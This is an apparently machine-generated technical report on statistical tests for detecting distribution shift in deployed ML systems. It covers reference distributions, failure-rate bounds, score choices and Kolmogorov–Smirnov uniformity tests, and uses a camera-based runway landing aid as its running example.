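# Statistical tests for detecting when an AI system has left its certified operating context

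## What the monitor tests and why the reference distribution matters

Operating-context monitoring uses statistical tests to check whether a deployed AI system still receives the kind of input on which its developers tested it. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and engineers estimate how often such a system fails by running it on further examples. The estimate is reliable for inputs like those in the test. If an operator takes a camera system built on daytime images and runs it at night, the estimate may no longer be accurate, even though the software hasn't changed.

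The *operating context* is the set of conditions a deployed system works in. A monitor can observe these conditions only through the system's inputs, so for the monitor, the operating context is a probability distribution over possible inputs. The *reference distribution* is the distribution of inputs under which the system was tested. A *certificate* is a documented bound on the system's failure rate, and it holds only for inputs from the reference distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) likewise say in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that safety claims in general are conditional on a defined domain, and that their guarantees cannot be assumed to hold outside it.

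### A landing aid

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a camera-based landing aid. A neural network draws a box around the runway in an image taken during the approach, and the aid computes the aircraft's position from the runway's location in the image. The specification covers fully visible runways with distinctive markings, in clear daylight without fog or rain. It also limits the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw, and requires it to be within a cone from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out, on a path angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and at most 4 degrees to the side. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appear in the training data.

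The network got about 20% of those images wrong, on a strict criterion that counts any missed or badly placed box as an error. No authority would certify that error rate, so the arithmetic below assumes a mature successor, tested on a fixed set of airports in clear daylight, with a certified failure rate of 0.1% of inputs. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent test inputs, even if the system handles all of them correctly, because a system with a 0.1% failure rate would still pass all 3,000 about 5% of the time.

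### The null hypothesis and the four outcomes

The monitor tests the *null hypothesis* that current inputs come from the reference distribution. It either raises an alarm or stays silent, and the hypothesis is either true or false, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Inputs come from the reference distribution | Inputs come from another distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor stays silent | Correct silence | Miss |
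| Monitor alarms | False alarm | Detection |

The *false-alarm rate*, which statisticians call the Type I error rate, is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. *Power* is the probability of an alarm when a given shift is present. A monitor has one false-alarm rate, but its power varies with the shift. For example, it may nearly always detect thick fog but almost never detect a slightly dirty lens. The designer can choose the false-alarm rate in advance because it depends only on the reference distribution, whereas power also depends on the shift, which nobody has seen yet.

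The monitor reduces each input to a *score*, a single number such as the brightness of an image or the network's confidence in its answer. Some shifts don't change the distribution of scores, so the test can't detect them. The monitor then turns the scores into a *p-value*, a number that falls at or below any level *a* with probability at most *a* when the null hypothesis is true. An alarm at p-values of 0.01 or less therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

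For example, the score might be distance to the runway, with a third of the reference images taken from more than 2 nautical miles out. If 18 of 20 new images, from 20 unrelated landings, are also taken from that far out, the p-value is about one in four million. This is the probability of a count of 18 or more under the null hypothesis, and it is small enough that the monitor alarms. The p-value is often misread as the probability that the context is unchanged. A large p-value does not show that the context matches either, because a test with little power usually misses a real change.

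"False alarm" has a second meaning in the engineering literature. Dario and colleagues count an alarm as false when the network would have been right about the image. In one experiment they added heavy artificial fog to the test images, and a simple monitor of image statistics rejected about 95% of them. Those rejections were correct detections in the statistical sense, because the distribution had changed. But the network would have handled most of the rejected images correctly, so most of the rejections were false alarms in the engineering sense. From here on, this report uses the term in its statistical sense.

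### Permitted ranges and probability distributions

Engineers usually describe the conditions in which a system may work as its *operational design domain*, or ODD, an idea that began in road-vehicle safety. A typical ODD is a list of parameters with permitted ranges. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, give examples such as altitude, lighting, weather and time of day (10 am to 2 pm, for instance). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, gives an industrial example. For a system that inspects photographs of welds, experts set acceptable conditions for brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and displacement of the piece (up to 5 millimetres).

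Better descriptions also include relations between parameters. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) separates an ODD's *taxonomy*, which lists the parameters and their ranges, from its *ontology*, which describes how one parameter limits another. For example, weather and visibility limit the landing speed of an aircraft. Even with these relations, the description only defines a region that an input lies inside or outside. It doesn't specify how often inputs fall in each part of that region.

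Their own method shows the difference. They merge near-identical flight records, place a smooth bump around each remaining condition, and draw the region's boundary where the combined height of the bumps falls below a threshold. They keep the number of visits to each condition as evidence of coverage, but it doesn't affect the region's shape. Ten thousand flights in still air and ten in a crosswind would give the same region if the two counts were swapped, but the average failure rate could be very different.

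Suppose, for example, that the landing aid fails on 0.02% of images from within 2 nautical miles and on 0.26% of images from farther out, where the runway looks small. If a third of the test images come from farther out, the average failure rate is 0.1%, as certified. An airline then changes its procedures, and 90% of the images come from between 2 and 3 nautical miles. The failure rate rises to about 0.24%, more than double the certified figure, but a range check doesn't detect the change because every image is still within range.

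A distribution can also change in a property that no range covers. Dario and colleagues altered their test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, at three strengths each, and left the aircraft's recorded position and attitude unchanged. Their range monitor checked only position and attitude, so it could not detect these changes. Under the strongest noise, the share of images with an error rose from 20% to 82%. Fog violates the written specification, which requires clear weather, but the dataset had no weather records to check. The specification did not mention sensor noise.

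Training data can also fall outside the permitted ranges. Of the 12,212 training images in the public dataset that Dario and colleagues used, only about 64% lay inside the approach cone, and they discarded the rest. Hodge and colleagues describe parts of the permitted domain that the data barely cover. For a traffic-sign reader built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the system to learn it.

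A range check is still worth having because it takes little compute, anyone can read it, and an authority can verify it line by line. But a certified failure rate is an average over a distribution of inputs, so the actual rate can change if that distribution shifts, even when every input stays in range.

### From matching inputs to a bound on failures

How much can the failure rate grow when the distribution changes? Write P for the reference distribution, Q for the current one, and F for the set of inputs on which the system fails. The certified rate bounds P(F), and the rate that matters now is Q(F). The *total variation distance* between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. "The input lies in F" is one such event, so the two probabilities of F differ by no more than that distance:

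Q(F) = P(F) + [Q(F) − P(F)] ≤ P(F) + TV(P, Q).

The failure rate in the new context is at most the certified rate plus the total variation distance. With a certified rate of 0.1% and a distance of 1%, the failure rate could be as high as 1.1%.

The same bound covers systems that fail at random on a given input. Let f(x) be the probability of failure on input x. For every threshold t between 0 and 1, the probability that f(x) exceeds t differs between P and Q by at most TV(P, Q). Under each distribution, the overall failure probability is the average of f, which equals the average of these threshold probabilities over all t. The overall failure probability therefore also differs between P and Q by at most TV(P, Q).

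A 1% change in the distribution can raise the failure rate elevenfold. Suppose one landing image in a hundred now shows a kind of runway that was absent from the tests, and the aid fails on all of them. The other 99% still fail at the old rate of 0.1%. The total failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or 1.099%, and the distance between the distributions is exactly 1%. The certificate doesn't rule this out, because the tests contained no such runway.

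The outcome is usually milder. In the example of the airline that changed its procedures, the share of distant images rose from a third to 90%, a total variation distance of about 57%. The bound on the failure rate is then about 57%, while the true rate is 0.24%. The bound is so high because it covers the case in which all the added probability falls on failures, and here nearly all of it fell on images that the aid handles well. The failure rate can even drop if the shift is toward easy inputs.

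The bound also shows that the contexts must match closely for a strict certificate to carry over. To guarantee a failure rate of no more than twice the certified 0.1%, the distance must be 0.1% or less. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the target for safety-critical aircraft functions such as flight control, a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per working hour. If a certificate put a rate that small on each input, a distance of 1% would be ten million times the certified rate.

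All of this requires F to be the same set in both contexts. That holds under *covariate shift*, where the distribution of inputs changes but the correct output for each input does not. It can fail under *concept shift*, where the correct output for a given input changes, and input data alone cannot reveal such a change.

### How a reference is fixed in practice

A monitor holds a *calibration sample*, a set of inputs known to come from the reference distribution, because the distribution itself is an abstraction that nobody can store. The monitor's designers set this sample aside to choose the thresholds. Somebody has to declare what the reference distribution is before drawing the sample.

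In European aviation, the applicant (the company seeking approval) makes the declaration. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, sets out the steps in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine-learning applications (March 2024). The applicant documents the operating conditions of the whole system, then refines them into an ODD for the learned component, adding parameters such as camera blur or contrast. Subject-matter experts review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. The applicant must also set requirements for the data's origin, traceability, protection against corruption and representativeness, and for independence between the training, validation and test sets.

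Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and an input domain. A statistical procedure then computes an upper bound on the failure rate over that domain. The advantage is that the developer no longer chooses the conditions under which its own system is tested. The sampling problem remains, however, because, as they concede, the reliability of any statistical verification depends on how the sample is drawn.

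A calibration sample should come from the same source as the test inputs behind the certificate. Training data is unsuitable because a network tends to be more confident on images it has learned from, so a threshold set on them would make ordinary new images look unusual. The calibration inputs and new inputs should also be *exchangeable* under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but images from the same approach are near-duplicates and so are not independent. Dario and colleagues split their data by runway because a random split of images would have put near-duplicates in both the training and validation sets. This left 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of 5 runways for validation. As a calibration sample, those 1,458 images would represent the five runways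 thoroughly but provide very little information about any other runway.

An unrepresentative calibration sample produces false alarms. Suppose 10% of the reference inputs are images taken in low winter sun, but the team collected its calibration sample in summer and set the threshold to flag the most extreme 1% of scores. If every low-sun image scores beyond that threshold, the monitor flags 10.9% of legitimate inputs.

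Contamination has the opposite effect, and it is worse because the operator sees few alarms and nothing appears to be wrong. Suppose 2% of the calibration sample is foggy images included by mistake, all with more extreme scores than any clear image. The threshold for the top 1% then falls in the middle of the foggy group. In operation, the monitor almost never alarms on clear images, but it misses half of the foggy ones, all of which it would have caught with a clean sample.

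Versioning the calibration sample helps protect it from gradual contamination. When alarms become a nuisance, a team may be tempted to refresh the sample with recent operational data. The monitor then compares this month with last month and can miss a drift of any size, as long as it is gradual. *ARC-2*, a company preprint on governing robots after deployment, treats the environmental distribution of the certification tests as part of the certified baseline (Eide and Holt, 2026). It allows a new baseline only after recertification, keeps the raw logs unchanged, and requires that failures confirmed in service be added to the new test set. Each calibration sample also needs a version number that ties it to one model, one sensor set-up and one certificate, because a new camera, a new image-processing step or a retrained network changes the scores even if the environment stays the same. EASA's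 guidance makes this simpler by covering only models that are frozen at the time of approval.

### What regulators and standards require

Aviation has the most explicit requirement. Under objective EXP-05 of Issue 02, applicants should design the system to monitor that its inputs stay within the ODD, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution", so a range check alone is not enough. Further objectives call for monitoring the outputs and the system's confidence in them, and for recording the results. EASA also expects applicants to keep assessing safety using data recorded in daily operation, for example by checking for drift in the inputs relative to the initial assumptions about the ODD.

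The objective specifies no statistical test, false-alarm rate or acceptable distance between distributions, so an applicant could presumably meet it with a weak test. Issue 02 is also guidance published in anticipation of rules, and EASA will initially accept supervised learning only in components below the two most critical assurance levels for airborne equipment. A related demand is that applicants show complete coverage of the ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods struggle to do this when there are many parameters.

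EASA's rules for AI are still changing. In November 2025 the agency published NPA 2025-07, proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper (EASA, 2026), which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and took comments until August 12. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation directors, EASA still listed both documents as proposals. It also suggested that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift after deployment. The same month, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* a move toward requirements specific to each aviation domain.

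The relevant standard for road vehicles is ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality. According to the survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), it stresses defining the ODD, detecting when the system has left it, and triggering a safe fallback. Range checks might satisfy the duty as summarized there, since it concerns leaving a domain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) contrasts its approach for aircraft, which starts from the data, with automotive ODDs, which tend to start from driving scenarios.

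The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 with obligations that apply in phases, is even more general. Eide and Holt cite Article 72(2), which requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate continuous compliance throughout the system's life. A change in the operating context is relevant to that evaluation, but Levy and Perl find no numerical threshold for acceptable risk in the Act and no technical method for verifying one. In June 2026 the EU Council gave final approval to a package that streamlines some of the rules, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The people who build the monitor still choose the test and its error rates.

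### One input, a batch, a stream

A monitor's task depends on how many inputs it judges at once. A pilot at 2 miles needs to know whether the current image is fit to use. An engineer reviewing last month's landings wants to know whether the images as a whole resembled those from the tests. An operator that runs the aid for years has no fixed date for checking and wants an alarm soon after the context changes.

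For a single input, the monitor can rank the new score among the scores of the calibration sample, which gives a *conformal p-value*. This can detect an image that is unusual in itself, but it is unlikely to detect the airline's new procedures, because a single image from 2.5 miles out is ordinary. Only the proportion of such images has changed, so the monitor needs a batch to detect the difference. It can transform the batch's scores so that they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis, then run a *uniformity test* on them. A common choice is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, which here is the largest vertical gap between the observed cumulative distribution function and the one for an even spread.

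Testing a data stream repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If an engineer runs a fresh batch test every day at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the days are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm within a year is about 97%. A monitor with no end date therefore needs a measure of evidence that remains valid however often anyone checks it. A *test martingale* is one such measure. It starts at 1 and does not grow on average under the null hypothesis that the stream matches the reference distribution, so a large value at any time is evidence against the match.

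Abrupt exits and gradual drift also call for different responses. Eide and Holt want a system to move immediately to a safe state when it abruptly leaves the permitted domain, as when a robot is wheeled into an unauthorised area. For gradual drift, they prescribe a review that ends in recertification or a revised ODD. For the landing aid, these responses would roughly be a go-around and a new round of tests, respectively.

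## Reducing inputs to a score that can be tested

Standard tests for comparing two distributions work best on single numbers, and a one-megapixel colour image consists of three million of them. Even if a monitor recorded only whether each number was high or low, there would be 2^3,000,000 possible images, and a calibration sample of a few thousand would cover practically none of them. Testing each number separately is hardly better, because keeping the total false-alarm rate at 1% would require a rate of about three in a billion for each test. Two text or sensor inputs may not have matching entries to compare, because sentences differ in length and sensors report at different rates.

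Monitors use a function *s* to turn each input *x* into a score *s(x)*, or a short list of scores, and run the test on those scores.

### What a fixed map preserves

If engineers fix the map from inputs to scores before they look at the data under test, the map adds no false alarms, however crude it is. A score below 0.5, for example, occurs for exactly those inputs that the map sends below 0.5. If the reference distribution P and the current distribution Q are equal, they give that set of inputs the same probability, and the same is true for every other event about the score. Equal input distributions therefore produce equal score distributions. Exchangeable inputs also produce exchangeable scores. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, point out that false-alarm control also holds when they compress the inputs before testing for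 changes in inputs and labels together.

The argument fails if engineers fit the map to the calibration sample, because ordinary new inputs can then look unusual compared with that sample, just as they can compared with training data. Engineers can instead fit the map to the system's training data and keep the calibration sample for the test.

Two different input distributions can have the same score distribution. Suppose the landing aid receives three kinds of image and the score is the network's confidence.

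| Kind of image | Confidence | Share in reference | Share now | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, sharp | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Far, sharp | 0.6 | 40% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Near, slightly blurred | 0.6 | 10% | 40% | 0.8% |

In both contexts, half of the images score 0.9 and half score 0.6. A test of these scores with a 1% false-alarm rate will therefore alarm 1% of the time in the new context, no matter how many images it uses, even though the failure rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.325%. A measure of sharpness would easily reveal the change.

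More generally, the total variation distance between the score distributions is never larger than TV(P, Q), the distance between the input distributions, because every event defined by the score is also an event defined by the input. A change in the score distribution is therefore evidence of a change in the inputs. But TV(P, Q) can be large even when the score distributions match closely, so a close match doesn't bound the failure rate.

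### Outputs of the deployed classifier

The score that requires the least extra computation is one the system already produces. A classifier's last layer outputs one raw number per class, called a *logit*, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The monitor can test only the largest probability, which is the classifier's confidence, or test each class's probability separately, which takes ten tests for ten classes. The *Bonferroni correction* runs each of those ten tests at a tenth of the intended false-alarm rate, which keeps the overall rate at or below the intended one.

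These outputs are well suited to detecting changes in how common each class is. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients are sick, it flags 17% of all patients. If the share of sick patients rises to 30%, and the two groups look the same as before, it flags 31%. Any change in the share of sick patients changes the share flagged, as long as the classifier flags the two groups at different rates. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) cites earlier work by Lipton and colleagues for the general condition, which is that the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it predicts each class for inputs of each true class, must be invertible.

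A monitor of a classifier's outputs cannot detect changes in the features that leave those outputs the same. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two chest X-ray classifiers. Each one reduces an image to 1,024 features and computes its 18 outputs as weighted sums of them. Because there are far more features than outputs, the features can change in many ways without altering any of the sums. The researchers added such a change to the features of 2,000 images, at three strengths for each classifier, and the outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor of five outputs detected none of the six changes, while a monitor of the features detected all six.

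They altered the features directly, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real images change in this way. But they also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or dimming them. In the median case, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that have no effect on the five outputs.

### Principal components, autoencoders and embeddings

*Principal component analysis* takes pixels or features, finds the directions in which the data vary most, and outputs each input's coordinates along the first few of them. It cannot detect changes along the directions it discards. The feature monitor of Badea and colleagues kept 64 components, and it missed all six changes they made to the features in a direction outside those 64. When the input is raw pixels, changes to small objects are especially likely to be missed. A damaged runway marking covers few pixels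 and adds little to the total variance, even if it matters to the landing aid.

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. The monitor tests the code, but it can also use the reconstruction error to score single inputs. The network is trained to reduce the average reconstruction error, so the code tends to lose fine detail, and the monitor can miss a shift confined to that detail.

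An *embedding* is the list of features that a trained network computes just before its last layer. It has the same length for every input, which is convenient for text because texts vary in length. Embeddings also work for data other than images and text. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) describes a method that trains a small network on labelled reference data, removes part of the network, and uses the rest to compute features for old and new data, which it then compares.

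The information an embedding leaves out depends on how the network was trained. The deployed classifier's embedding contains more than its outputs do, but it still emphasises features useful for the task. Engineers can instead use a *self-supervised* network, which learns from unlabelled data. One common method trains the network to give altered copies of the same image similar embeddings. These embeddings often retain more general detail, but they may barely change with the lighting if the alterations included changes in brightness.

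### Domain classifiers

The maps above are the same for every shift, but engineers can adapt to the shift at hand by training a new classifier, called a *domain classifier*, to tell reference inputs from current ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. Engineers take equal numbers of reference and current inputs, label them 0 and 1, shuffle them, and hold some out. They train the classifier on the rest and count how many held-out inputs it labels correctly. If the two distributions are equal, the inputs contain no information about the labels, so the classifier is right half the time on average. The number of correct answers among *n* held-out inputs then follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2, which gives the p-value.

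The accuracy must come from held-out data because a classifier can memorise its training examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Every training example is closest to itself, so the accuracy on the training data is 100% even when both samples come from the same distribution, and a test based on that figure would always raise an alarm. The held-out inputs play no part in training, so the classifier is a fixed function when it is applied to them. Near-duplicates have to stay on the same side of this split too, or the classifier can score well by recognising a runway it saw in training.

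The accuracy also has a direct link to the total variation distance. Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels as current. With equal numbers from both sources, its expected accuracy is

½[1 − P(A)] + ½Q(A) = ½ + ½[Q(A) − P(A)] ≤ ½ + ½TV(P, Q).

An expected accuracy of 55% therefore means the distance is at least 10%. *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) notes that accuracy is typically close to 50% and that people should not confuse it with a p-value. A modest accuracy can be strong evidence. For example, 550 correct answers out of 1,000 give a p-value below 0.001.

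Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the test's power. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a domain classifier with an expected accuracy of 55% detects the shift about 26% of the time with 100 held-out inputs and about 94% of the time with 1,000. However, holding out more inputs leaves fewer for training. A simple classifier needs little training data but misses complicated differences, which only a flexible classifier with enough examples can find.

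Monitors often have a large reference sample but only a small current one. In *From Imbalance to Evidence*, Zhou and Yu (2026) show that this imbalance can weaken the test considerably, because a classifier can reduce its training error by favouring the larger group. They divide the larger sample into blocks about the size of the smaller one and train a classifier on each block paired with the small sample. They then evaluate all the classifiers on the same held-out data and combine the p-values using a rule that accounts for the shared data. In their simulations, this method usually had more power than competing methods when the imbalance was severe, and it controlled the false alarm rate.

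Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) left domain classifiers out of their comparison in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* because a continuous monitor would have to train a new one for every batch.

### The ranking in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of these scores on image data. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They simulated shifts by adding noise at three strengths, by rotating, moving and enlarging images, by removing examples of one class, and by making *adversarial* changes, small alterations designed to mislead a classifier. Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, or of the class in question. Batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, the false-alarm rate was 5%, and they averaged the results over five random splits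 of the data.

For most representations, they applied both a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each coordinate, with a Bonferroni correction, and a kernel test to all coordinates jointly. They used a chi-squared test for predicted classes and a binomial test for the domain classifier. The table gives the share of shifts detected, using the coordinate-by-coordinate results where both kinds of test were possible.

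| Representation | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projection | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Trained autoencoder | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted class only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
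| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The softmax outputs of an ordinary classifier performed best at every sample size shown. Keeping only the predicted class removed much of their advantage. The domain classifier did badly with small batches, probably in part because it could train on only half of each batch. The kernel tests worked best with representations from an untrained autoencoder with random weights, detecting 61% of shifts with 1,000 images.

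The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of representation. With softmax outputs, the test detected 54% of large shifts from only 20 images. It detected 14% of small shifts with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 54% with 10,000. When only a tenth of the images had changed, it detected 25% of shifts with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. There is a theoretical justification for using softmax outputs to detect the removal of examples of one class, yet the test caught this change only 7% of the time with 100 images. In theory, the score distribution must change, but the change can be too small to detect in a batch of that size.

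The tests also flagged the standard division of MNIST into training and test data, which users generally assume is random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that it is easy to construct shifts that disappear in a reduced representation, but thought such shifts very unlikely unless an adversary chose them. Their evidence was an average over one set of artificial changes to very small images, and a different mix of shifts could produce a different ranking.

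### How the ranking has held up

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023) moved the comparison to ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. It used three pretrained networks, batches of 10 to 1,000 images, and shifts that included noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial changes and two sets of unusual natural images. It scored each detector by the probability that it rates a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

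Softmax outputs again did better than embeddings in large batches. With 1,000 images, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests reached 98% to 100% on softmax outputs, depending on the network, and 79% to 86% on embeddings. With 10 images, embeddings did better for two of the three networks.

The paper's own detector did best overall. It measures confidence by how concentrated the softmax probabilities are, and sets ten thresholds so that a known share of reference images lies above each one. It then adds up the amounts by which the shares in a new batch fall short. With batches of 50 images it reached 94% to 95%, compared with 82% to 89% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on softmax outputs. Comparing average confidence, on essentially the same score, reached only 74% to 85%, because averaging lost much of the evidence in the scores.

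The detector is also fast, because it stores only ten thresholds and their bounds. With a million reference images, it needed about half a millisecond per batch, compared with 97 seconds for the softmax tests. But the basic version detects only drops in confidence. Its false-alarm rate also needs checking on reference batches, because in a batch of 50 the share above a threshold often falls a little short by chance.

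The ranking was different for medical images. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated shifts in 130,486 images of the retina and found that domain classifiers performed best overall. With 500 training images and test batches of 500, a domain classifier always detected a shift toward lower-quality images or toward patients with other eye diseases. Only the domain classifier could detect a shift to exclusively female patients, and human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from such images. It detected this shift 79% of the time with 30,000 training images, but with 1,000 its detection rate was no higher than the false-alarm rate.

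In a study of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images, Roschewitz and colleagues found that the best score depends on the type of shift. Tests on classifier outputs were clearly better than tests on features at detecting changes in the frequency of a disease, but worse at detecting changes in the scanner or the patient population. On batches of 250 mammogram exams, the output test detected 25% of scanner changes, while feature tests detected at least 80%, whichever trained network supplied the features. The output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. Tests on features from self-supervised networks detected 85% of these changes with 250 images and all of them with 1,000.

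Results from 2026 are consistent with this. Badea and colleagues altered X-ray images in 30 ways. With 200 images from each side of the comparison, the feature monitor alarmed in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. False alarms were rare for both. The researchers then repeated the experiment with two networks of other designs, this time changing the features only as much as needed to shift the outputs. The output monitor detected all four of the larger changes and the feature monitor detected none. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) covers detectors that judge one image at a time. Among those that had no labelled examples of shifted data, logit-based detectors were the weakest on altered versions of ImageNet.

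Even with the same representation, detection can depend on the choice of test. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to another, which cut one network's accuracy from 98% to 84%. They ran eight tests from two software libraries on that network's embeddings. With batches of only 16 images, one test detected the shift consistently while another rarely did, and the results changed with other networks and other photographs. They measured detection only on shifted batches, so a test that raises too many false alarms would also score well.

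The ranking in *Failing Loudly* therefore holds for shifts that alter the classifier's answers, but not for changes in cameras or populations. Since nobody knows in advance which kind will occur, Roschewitz and colleagues combine both scores by testing every softmax output and a self-supervised embedding, with a Bonferroni correction across all the tests. With 1,000 images, this method detected nearly every shift they tried more than 80% of the time.

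False alarms stayed near the intended 5% on most of their datasets but were somewhat more frequent for mammograms. The researchers attribute this to small random differences between batches in a task with very uneven class sizes. Another possible cause is that each exam contributes four images, which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test treats as independent. The landing aid would have the same problem with successive images from one approach.

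## Testing a batch of inputs for uniformity

Engineers first choose a score, such as confidence, brightness or reconstruction error, then compute it for each of the *m* inputs in a batch. Each score has its own reference distribution, but a standard transformation puts them all on the same scale, so the same test and thresholds work for any score.

### The probability integral transform

Let *F* be the cumulative distribution function of the score under the reference distribution, so *F(s)* is the probability that a reference input scores *s* or less. The *probability integral transform* replaces each score *s* with *F(s)*. For example, if 26% of reference images have a confidence of 0.68 or less, a confidence of 0.68 becomes 0.26.

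If the score is continuous, meaning that no single value has positive probability, the transformed values are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 under the null hypothesis. For any number *u* between 0 and 1, there is a score *s* with *F(s)* = *u*. A transformed value is at most *u* when the original score is at most *s*, which happens with probability *F(s)* = *u*, as the definition of a uniform distribution requires. Any change in the distribution of the score makes the transformed values non-uniform. For example, a general drop in confidence produces too many values near 0.

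### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

Sort the transformed values of the batch from the smallest, U₁, to the largest, U_m. Their cumulative distribution function is a staircase that rises by 1/m at each value, and under the null hypothesis it should stay close to the diagonal. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic D is the largest vertical gap between the two. The gap can only peak at a step, so it is enough to check both sides of each one:

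D = max over k of the larger of (k/m − U_k) and (U_k − (k−1)/m).

The monitor raises an alarm if D exceeds √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), where α is the chosen false-alarm rate. This threshold comes from an inequality that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956 and Massart later sharpened (Jacobs and Phillips, *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance*, 2025). By this inequality, the probability that D reaches ε for *m* independent uniform values is at most 2exp(−2mε²). Setting this bound equal to α and solving for ε gives the threshold. For a batch of 100 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is √(3.689/200), or 0.136.

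The formula produces slightly too few alarms. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2018) tabulates exact thresholds of 0.134 for a batch of 100, 0.409 for 10 and 0.563 for 5.

A batch of five images is small enough to test by hand. Suppose the landing aid has processed one image from each of five unrelated approaches in slightly hazy weather.

| k | Confidence | U_k | k/5 − U_k | U_k − (k−1)/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
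| 1 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.29 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.43 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.54 | −0.34 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.38 | −0.18 |

The largest gap is 0.54, at the fourth image. Four of the five images are in the lowest 26% of reference confidences, but the monitor raises no alarm because the gap is just under the exact threshold of 0.563. The same gap in a batch of ten would be well above the threshold for that batch size.

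### Which departures each statistic detects

D depends only on the point where the gap is widest. Two other statistics use the whole curve. The *Cramér–von Mises* statistic is *m* times the area under the squared gap. The *Anderson–Darling* statistic divides the squared gap at each point *u* by u(1−u) before taking the area, which gives much more weight to the two ends. The *chi-square* statistic instead divides the interval into bins, squares the difference between the observed and expected counts in each bin, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results.

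The table shows the results of all four tests on batches of 100 values. Each batch follows its pattern exactly, without the random scatter of real data. The chi-square test uses ten equal bins. The last row gives the thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Pattern in the batch | KS | Cramér–von Mises | Anderson–Darling | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 values below 0.001, the rest evenly spread | 0.10 | 0.33 | 6 (alarm) | 9 |
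| Density falls steadily from 1.4 at 0 to 0.6 at 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 (alarm) | 2.7 (alarm) | 5 |
| 15 values moved from the range 0.5–0.8 to 0.2–0.5 | 0.15 (alarm) | 0.45 | 1.9 | 15 |
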